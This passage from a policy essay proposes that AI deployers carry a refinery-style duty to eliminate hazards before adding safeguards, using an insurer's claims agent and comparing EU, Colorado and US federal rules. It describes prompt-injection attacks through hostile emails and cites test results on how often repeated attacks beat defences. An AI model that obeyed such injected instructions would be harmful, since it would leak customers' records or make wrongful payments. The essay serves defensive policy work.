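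The duty to search public information for safety measures would also need changes. Refineries can find such information hard to obtain, but an AI team would have the opposite problem, because researchers publish a great deal and much of it is soon out of date. The duty could limit the search to four sources from the previous two years:

- reports and rules from government agencies
- the security guidance of the model's developer
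- measures in use at companies doing similar work, which for the insurer would include banks and payment firms
- published tests of defences, even if no company has adopted them yet

Without published tests, the team could ignore a promising design until a competitor tried it. But a laboratory result would oblige the team only to consider a measure, not to recommend it.

### Recommendations at all five levels

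The refinery rule's order of recommendations carries over to AI deployers, but the requirement that a team eliminate hazards "to the greatest extent feasible" would have to change. People did most jobs before AI did them, so not using AI is nearly always feasible, and applying the requirement literally could prohibit a large share of useful deployments. Refineries do not have this problem because nobody expects a team to recommend that the company stop making petrol.

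Before the analysis begins, the deployer should therefore write down the purpose of the service as the result customers need, such as "pay valid claims within one working day", rather than the method, such as "pay claims without staff". The team would then have to recommend any feasible measure that still achieved that result.

| Level | Wrongful payments | Leak of policy records |
|---|---|---|
| First-order inherent safety measure | The agent assesses claims, but only staff can pay them | The agent has no access to records, and separate software tells it only whether a policy covers the claim |
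| Second-order inherent safety measure | The agent pays from an account that never holds more than $100,000, which staff refill after checking recent payments | The agent receives a copy of the one record it needs |
| Passive safeguard | Payment software enforces a $500 limit and pays only the bank account already on the policy | The email system lets the agent write only to the claimant's registered address |
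| Active safeguard | A detector looks for hidden instructions, and an alarm stops payments if their number rises suddenly | A program blocks replies that contain another person's details |
| Procedural safeguard | Staff approve unusual payments | Staff check a sample of replies and practise shutting the agent down |

Some of the measures in the table can be used together. If staff make every payment, the small account is unnecessary, but the detector would still be useful because a hostile email could mislead the agent into recommending a false claim.

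The refinery rule requires layers of protection to be independent, and a similar duty for AI deployers should too. If the insurer used the same model for the agent and the detector, one cleverly worded email might cause both to fail. The insurer should at least test the two together instead of multiplying their separate failure rates.

Refinery teams must also consider human factors, including staffing, fatigue and the time a task takes. Suppose the agent approves 4,000 payments a month and an employee needs four minutes to check each one. The checks would take 267 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs. If the insurer gave all of them to one person, that person would have about two minutes for each, and the control would be largely ineffective.

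The AI version should also borrow the amended Program 4's requirement that the team explain why it rejected any measure it analysed but did not recommend. Otherwise an insurer could avoid a difficult refusal by persuading the team not to recommend a measure.

### Refusing or replacing a recommendation

The refinery rule's three grounds for refusal need little change. The insurer could reject a recommendation based on a material factual error, for example if the team thought the agent could read medical reports when it could not. It could also reject a recommendation that was irrelevant to preventing a major incident, or one that was infeasible, though cost alone would not make it infeasible.

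The refinery rule leaves unclear whether its limit on cost arguments applies to the team as well as the employer. The AI version should apply it to both. It should also define "solely" by requiring the deployer to identify a practical obstacle besides the price. A finding of infeasibility should expire after a year at most, because new software may come on sale within months, whereas a refinery's reasons for keeping its steel may hold for a long time.

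The refinery rule's limits on substitutes should apply to AI deployers too. The insurer could not keep the agent's access to every record and promise a better detector instead of restricting it. It could still replace one safeguard with another that protected at least as well, but engineers have much less experience comparing safeguards for AI. The deployer should therefore have to test both on its own system, against attackers who can try several times, because a safeguard that looks adequate against single attempts may fail against repeated ones. In *On Task, Off Track*, on the harder set of tests, the share of attacks that produced a wrong result from the model GLM-5.3 rose from 16 per cent with one attempt to 41 per cent with three.

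Team members' right to comment on a refusal would apply to AI deployers unchanged. The claims handler, for example, may know that customers rarely need something the insurer says is essential to them.

### Deadlines and interim safeguards

An AI deployer should carry out or resolve the recommendations before launch, as a refinery must for a new process. The design is easiest to change then, and no customer depends on the service yet. The refinery deadlines are much too long for systems already in use, because a deployer might replace its model several times in the 30 months a refinery is given to complete ordinary work.

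| Corrective action | Refinery deadline | Possible AI deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a permission or limit | 30 months, with no shorter period for simple changes | 7 days |
| Building new equipment or software | 30 months if no shutdown is necessary | 6 months |
| Work recommended after an incident or audit | 18 months | 3 months |
| Work that must wait for a shutdown or a supplier | The next scheduled turnaround | The next contract renewal, or 12 months if sooner |

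The duty to protect people in the meantime could be stricter than at a refinery, because the insurer can withdraw a permission in minutes, while a crude unit takes hours to shut down and stopping it can itself be dangerous. If the insurer's engineers needed six months to restrict the agent's access to records, they could give the agent a temporary copy containing only the 5,000 policies with open claims, so that a leak would expose 5,000 people instead of 200,000.

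Switching off an agent is easy only if someone else can do its work. The refinery rule requires a company to assess the effect on safety before it reduces staffing in areas such as operations or maintenance for more than 90 days. Before cutting its claims department, the insurer should similarly have to show that the remaining staff could handle urgent claims without the agent. A hospital or an emergency call centre would need a more careful plan, because a sudden shutdown could endanger patients.

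The rule also gives the qualified operator in charge of a refinery unit the authority to shut it down. The insurer should likewise authorize the employee supervising the agent to shut it down, including at night and on weekends. A senior manager should be responsible for compliance, as the refinery manager is.

### Records

Refineries keep their hazard control analyses for the life of the process. AI deployments can be short, and a company may discover a leak long after it has retired the agent that caused it. A deployer should therefore keep its analyses, refusals and team comments for five years after the deployment ends.

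Investigators at Richmond could examine the burst pipe, but an inspector looking into a wrongful payment may find that the supplier has withdrawn the model and the insurer has rewritten its instructions. The insurer would therefore have to keep a log of the agent's actions and records of the model version, instructions, permissions and test results at each date. Keeping every customer email would create another hazard, since someone could steal them, so the insurer could delete most of the emails sooner than the log.

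Refineries must begin investigating an incident within 48 hours. The insurer should preserve its records immediately, before an automatic update or deletion destroys the evidence.

An AI regulator would oversee far more companies than Cal/OSHA does and would not know which analyses to request, so deployers should send it every refusal within 30 days. Program 4 requires local agencies to publish analyses of new processes on their websites within 30 days, while protecting trade secrets. An AI regulator could publish summaries instead, because a full account of an agent's weaknesses would help attackers.

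### Three refusals at the insurer

Suppose the insurer did not set up the small account before launch, so the duty covers both payments and records. The insurer then rejects three of the team's recommendations.

| Reason for refusal | Recommended measure | Document the insurer would need | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs too much | Give the agent only the record for the current claim | Itemised quotes, a practical obstacle besides the price, and a comparison with cheaper ways to achieve the same restriction | Whether the agent's login opens an unrelated record, and whether the existing database already allows restrictions |
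| It defeats the purpose of the service | Let only staff make payments | The purpose as written before the analysis, and a trial on the same claims with and without the measure | The date of the statement, the trial data, and how quickly staff paid claims before the insurer had an agent |
| No supplier offers it | Use a narrower model that can extract details from claims but cannot follow other instructions | The specification, the list of suppliers approached, their dated replies, and an assessment of building the model in-house | Whether the suppliers confirm their replies, whether the specification was needlessly demanding, and whether a competitor uses such a model |

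The insurer estimates that restricting access to records would cost $400,000. Spread over five years, that is about $6,700 a month, well below the expected loss of $20,000 a month from a leak. On these figures, its refusal to restrict access would fail even if the law let companies weigh cost against safety. But if only one hostile email in 1,000 asked for records, the expected loss would be $2,000 a month and the comparison would favour the insurer. Nobody knows the true proportion well enough to base the decision on it.

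Requiring a practical obstacle avoids this problem. If the insurer showed that its database is too old to separate one customer's record from another's, the inspector could ask why it had not put a small program between the agent and the database to fetch one record at a time. If that would work, the insurer's refusal would not be justified. If the program would take a year to build, the insurer could justify a later deadline but would need to use the temporary copy of open claims until then.

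The agent's written purpose is to pay valid claims within one working day, and two employees could check 4,000 payments a month within that limit. The insurer argues that customers want fast payment and that waiting for staff would make the agent pointless, but the agent would still meet its written purpose with these checks. They would take 267 hours a month and cost $12,000 at $45 an hour. The insurer's real objection is this expense, which cannot justify refusal by itself.

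This seems harsh when the expected loss from wrongful payments is at most $1,000 a month. The recommendation addresses the rare weekend when one trick works hundreds of times, but the insurer could have handled that more cheaply by setting up the small account before launch, and it still can. Once the account is in place, the payments can no longer cause a major incident, and the insurer can ask the team to revise its analysis.

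An argument from purpose would be stronger for emergency payments. A family whose house burns down at midnight may need $500 for a hotel before any employee is at work. The insurer could reasonably let the agent keep making those payments and leave other payments to staff.

Some safeguards make an agent work less well rather than pay claims more slowly, and a deployer can measure that too. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the strictest defence on an older model, GPT-4o mini, cut successful attacks from 45 to 5 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 70 to 32.5 per cent. An insurer that found similar results with its own claims and a current model would have a serious case for refusing that defence, but it would also have to test less disruptive ones. One of these kept GPT-4o mini's task completion at 75 per cent and let 12.5 per cent of attacks through.

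An insurer's refusal is most likely to succeed when it is based on supply, because the insurer cannot easily make a developer sell a product that does not exist. But this ground applies only to the model. The insurer controls the agent's permissions, data and accounts, so it could not cite a supplier's reply as a reason not to restrict them unless it had bought the whole system as a package. Even then, it could look for another package or withdraw the feature.

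The inspector would need to examine the specification most closely, because every supplier would say no if the insurer asked for a model that handled claims in 40 languages and never made a mistake. The inspector could compare the specification with what the current agent does and contact a few suppliers independently. A valid refusal should last six months, after which the insurer would have to ask again.

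## Whether the refinery model suits AI

The argument for giving AI deployers a duty like the refineries' has five premises:

1. Current law lets deployers add safeguards without first considering whether to eliminate the hazard.
2. Safer ways of setting up an AI system exist, and a team can rank them.
3. Deployers have the knowledge and control to choose them.
4. Inspectors can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.
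5. The harm the duty would prevent is worth the cost.

A weak premise does not always defeat the argument. For example, if small companies lack the knowledge to choose safer designs, the duty could still apply to large ones.

### What the law already requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to California's ranking. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 9* puts "elimination or reduction of risks" through design first, as far as technically feasible. Controls on the remaining risks come next, followed by information and training for deployers.

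Unlike the refinery rule, Article 9 lets a company reduce a risk without first trying to eliminate it. The remaining risk only has to be "judged to be acceptable", an exception that California left out. The article also covers only risks that a company can reasonably deal with through design, development or technical information. It does not require anyone to consider whether AI should be used for the task at all.

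Article 9 binds providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems or supply them under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Most of these duties are procedural safeguards on California's ranking.

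Article 27 also requires public bodies, companies providing public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the assessment must include the likely harms, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur. The deployer does not have to consider a safer design, but it must send the results to a regulator. California refineries hand over their analyses only on request.

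The Act treats a deployer as a provider, which must comply with Article 9, if the deployer substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A bank that set up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants would have to comply, for example. Article 9 would probably not apply to the insurer's claims agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing life and health insurance but not paying small claims.

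None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

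From 2 December 2026, the same regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The regulation's examples, which it does not rank, include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering what it produces. A deployer can use a system that lacks these safeguards as long as the deployer's own purpose is lawful.

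*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* observes that the United States has relied more on voluntary guidance. It does have some binding rules, however. In 2024, Colorado passed the first American law with broad duties for deployers. Businesses criticised its requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the 2024 law will never take effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) called the new regime "lighter-touch".

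The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated decisions about insurance claims, so it would apply to the insurer's agent. The insurer would have to tell claimants that it uses AI and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. It would also have to let them correct their data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An insurer could therefore argue that a review costs too much, but a refinery cannot use that argument to reject a recommendation. The law does not address the agent's access to other customers' records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the developer xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

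California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. A company that only uses such a model has no duties under either law, but California's privacy regulations apply to businesses that use automated technology for important decisions about people. They require a risk assessment, notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out.

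Federal agencies have a duty that looks more like the refineries'. In a 2025 memo, OMB told them to follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI and to stop using it if they could not properly mitigate the risks. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice but must publish the waiver, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The previous administration's 2024 memo also had a waiver process, the Federation of American Scientists notes. But agencies try safeguards first and give up the AI only if those fail, which is the reverse of California's order.

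| Law | Deployer's main duties | Must it consider elimination first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and suspend | Only if it counts as a provider, and then elimination ranks equally with reduction |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | No |
| California privacy regulations | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | No |
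| OMB memo, for federal agencies | Minimum practices, or stop using the AI | No, it comes last |

The first premise is therefore true of nearly all deployers. In Europe it will become somewhat less true from December 2027.

### Whether deployers can choose safer designs

Safer configurations exist, but some are easier to rank than others. The tests of prompt injection gave mixed results for both fixed restrictions and weaker models. Limits on permissions and data access are much easier to rank. For example, no experiment is needed to show that withholding a medical record from an agent prevents a leak, because the agent cannot reveal a record it cannot access, however skilled the attacker.

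Deployers also have more control over permissions and data than over the knowledge built into a model. But a dentist who buys a ready-made booking assistant may not control its permissions or data, or even be able to find out what it can access.

New laws will give deployers some of the information they lack. Colorado will require developers to disclose known limitations, when not to use the system, and important updates. In the EU, a company that turns someone else's AI into a high-risk system will be entitled to information about how it fails and to technical access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this obligation by clearly prohibiting such a change. It could put that prohibition in its standard terms, and its customers would then have to test the system without its help.

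So the second and third premises hold for permissions and data, at least when a company builds its own agent or can configure the one it buys, but they are doubtful for the choice of model.

### Checking refusals and paying for the duty

California's fines have been small and its inspectors may not read the analyses, so there is little reason for confidence about enforcement. Checking would be easier for AI in one respect, because an inspector can test an agent's access to records directly, while judging a refinery's refusal to use a new alloy takes knowledge of corrosion and the plant's history. Refusals that depend on a model's behaviour would be harder to check.

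The cost of the duty depends heavily on the size of the deployer. In the insurer example, the expected loss is $240,000 a year from leaked records and at most $12,000 from wrongful payments. Restricting access to records costs $400,000, or $80,000 a year over five years. If the analysis costs another $100,000 a year, the duty would break even by preventing 71 per cent of the losses (180,000 ÷ 252,000). The restriction alone should achieve that, because it would prevent nearly all of the leaks.

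A company one-hundredth the insurer's size would receive a hundredth as many hostile emails and hold a hundredth as many records, so its expected loss from leaks would be one ten-thousandth of the insurer's.

| Deployer | Expected loss a year | Cost of the duty a year | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $252,000 | $180,000 | 71% |
| The insurer, if one hostile email in 1,000 asks for records instead of one in 100 | $36,000 | $180,000 | Cannot break even |
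| An insurer one-hundredth the size | $144 | $1,000 for even a brief analysis | Cannot break even |

These figures are invented, and the second row shows how much the answer depends on a number nobody knows. The comparison between the first and last rows is more robust. Small deployers create far less risk than large ones, but their analyses are not cheaper by nearly as much, so a duty that applied to everyone would waste a great deal of money.

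A large deployer might still not take the precaution voluntarily. California's refiners bore about 5 per cent of the losses from their worst accidents. If the insurer bore the same share of the cost of a leak, restricting access would save it about $12,000 a year and cost $80,000. The rest of the benefit would go to its customers.

### Objections to the duty

AI may have too many deployers for the refinery model to work. California had only eleven refineries to inspect in late 2025, and enforcement was still thin. If an AI duty covered 10,000 deployments and deployers refused two recommendations a year for each, the regulator would receive 20,000 refusals annually. An inspector who spent a day on each refusal could examine about 200 a year, so the regulator would need about 100 inspectors just to review them. With 500 deployments, it would need about five.

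The best reply is to cover fewer deployers and let them share work. Under Article 27, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. A supplier that sells the same claims agent to 50 insurers could do most of the analysis once, and each insurer would then analyse only what it had changed, such as the data it connected. Sharing work in this way makes the duty manageable only if it covers a limited set of deployers.

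One objection is that the methods for controlling AI hazards are immature. Refinery engineers have studied corrosion for decades, while a defence against prompt injection may be obsolete within a year. The EU had to postpone duties it had already enacted because the technical standards were late, which supports this objection.

Since the 1970s, computer security specialists have advised giving programs only the permissions they need. A regulator could therefore require companies to restrict an agent's access to a database without waiting for a standard on how well models should resist attack. The lack of standards is a much stronger objection to a duty to choose a safer model, since nobody can yet reliably measure a model's safety for every job.

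A company might comply only on paper, producing the required documents and changing nothing, or it might define its system so that the duty did not apply. Something like the second has happened with the federal rules. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the government, advised in August 2026 that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fell outside the category needing extra scrutiny. The EU's amendments make something similar possible, because whether an AI component of a product serves a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider intended, and purposes such as convenience or efficiency do not count.

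A duty could avoid much of this if its scope depended on what an agent can access. An inspector can test whether an agent has access to 200,000 records, even if the company calls it a "summarising assistant". The quality of the analysis is harder to guarantee. The EU's AI Office will publish a questionnaire for Article 27 assessments, possibly with an automated tool to help complete it. That will save small organisations time but also make stock answers easy to produce. Publishing totals of accepted and refused recommendations would help, because a company whose team never recommended anything difficult would stand out.

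Agents complete fewer tasks under strong restrictions such as CaMeL's, so a company required to use them might abandon a useful service. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and that its amendments only provided more time. The European Commission had promised rules that would not disproportionately increase the cost of AI products, in a passage quoted in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023).

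The drafted duty partly answers this objection by letting a deployer write down the result its customers need and reject measures that would prevent it. Average test results are also a poor guide to a particular job, and the strongest models lost less performance than the others. But the duty does not let a company refuse a measure merely because it is expensive and the risk is small. Some worthwhile services would therefore never launch, and only a high threshold for applying the duty would keep that loss small.

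**Harm from whatever replaces the AI.** If an insurer stops its AI agent from making payments, staff will make them instead, and staff make mistakes too. The agent in the example makes 0.2 wrongful payments a month. If employees wrongly approved one claim in 5,000, they would make 0.8 a month on 4,000 claims. Removing the agent's authority would then quadruple routine errors, but it would also prevent someone from using the same trick on the agent 300 times in a weekend.

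This resembles the refinery with the smaller tank and the extra deliveries. California's rule has no method for comparing the two risks, and an AI duty copied from it would have the same gap. The AI duty should require the team to analyse the replacement as well as the AI, using the same measures of harm. The insurer might then let the agent keep its authority to pay but give it the small account, which avoids both the extra errors and the worst weekend. In medicine the comparison could easily favour the AI, and a team should be free to recommend keeping it.

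### Liability, outcome standards and safety cases

Supporters of liability would let deployers set up their systems as they like and make them pay for the harm they cause. A company knows its own business better than any inspector, so it can find the cheapest effective precautions, and it need not analyse hazards that hardly matter. Contracts can undermine liability by shifting the cost to someone else. Colorado's new law voids clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

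Liability works best when victims know who harmed them and can prove it. A customer whose stolen records turn up in a fraud two years later may not know which company leaked them. A small company may be unable to pay for the damage from a large leak, and its owners would then have less reason to prevent one. Liability can complement a duty to implement, since a written refusal would be useful evidence in court. Companies might respond by having lawyers draft their analyses, which would make the analyses less candid.

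An outcome standard sets a limit on harm and leaves the method to the company. Its supporters point out that a limit on wrongful payments, for example, cannot go out of date the way a rule about methods can. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's revision as a move towards regulating real-world outcomes. But the statute's duties for deployers mostly concern notices and reviews, and they set no limit on errors. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act comes a little closer to an outcome standard, because providers must test their systems against thresholds they set in advance.

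Outcome standards suit frequent, measurable failures. If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a company could run about 3,000 varied tests and show that no attack succeeded. The result would hold only for attacks like those in the tests. Rare disasters are a bigger problem for outcome standards. The insurer expects a leak about once in 42 years, and it would need about 125 years without one to show with the same confidence that the true rate was no higher, so a regulator has to look at the design for such hazards.

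The Chemical Safety Board once proposed safety cases for California's refineries. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Advocates like this approach for new technology because the regulator need not know in advance which precautions to require. A safety case also covers the whole system, whereas analysts doing a hazard control analysis can deal with each hazard competently and still miss how the hazards interact.

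The weakness of the safety case approach is the phrase "safe enough". A company could argue that its detectors make a leak very unlikely, much as Chevron's measurements suggested that its pipe would last. The regulator would need enough expertise to find the flaw in that argument. A rule could reduce this danger by requiring every safety case to explain why the company had not eliminated each major hazard.

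| Approach | What it would mean for the agent's access to every record | When it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The insurer pays for a leak and decides for itself whether to restrict access | Victims cannot trace the leak, or the insurer cannot pay |
| Outcome standard | The insurer must keep leaks below a set rate | Leaks are too rare to measure |
| Safety case | The insurer must convince a regulator that the access is safe enough | The regulator lacks the expertise to challenge the argument |
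| Duty to implement | The insurer must restrict access unless it shows that this is infeasible | The team never recommends the restriction |

The duty to implement has the clearest advantage where a disaster is rare, its victims are outsiders and a simple design change would prevent it. Access to large stores of records fits that description well. Liability or an outcome standard would deal more cheaply with ordinary errors that do not fit it, such as a chatbot's wrong answers about opening hours.

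### Narrower versions of the duty

A duty limited to high-consequence agents would answer most of the objections. It would cover only agents that can act without a person's approval and could cause a major incident, such as exposing 10,000 people's records or losing $1 million. The smaller insurer, with 2,000 customers, would be exempt unless its agent could move a lot of money. A company could also become exempt by reducing what its agent can access.

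The duty could be narrower still, covering only permissions, data and spending limits. Deployers of high-consequence agents would have to remove any access the agent did not need, or document why they could not. They would not have to choose a weaker model or adopt a system like CaMeL. This version relies on the best-established engineering, and an inspector could check a deployer's refusal to remove access. It would do little about an agent that misuses access it does need, such as one that makes bad decisions about patients' treatment. A safety case would suit those systems better.

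Federal agencies would be a sensible place to try a similar duty. They already have to identify high-impact AI, follow minimum practices and publish waivers. OMB could add a minimum practice that requires an agency to consider removing a dangerous permission before relying on a safeguard, and to publish its reasons if it keeps the permission. Agencies would still have some freedom to classify their systems as exempt. But the public could read their reasons for refusing, which residents near California's refineries still cannot do when a refinery refuses a safer option.

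Where a company buys a packaged agent, the duty should fall mainly on the supplier. The EU's division between providers and deployers is a useful model, although it would need a stricter ranking than Article 9 has. The supplier would have to offer settings that remove each dangerous permission, and the customer would have to use them unless it could justify refusing. The dentist could then switch off the booking assistant's access to patients' medical histories without understanding how the model works.
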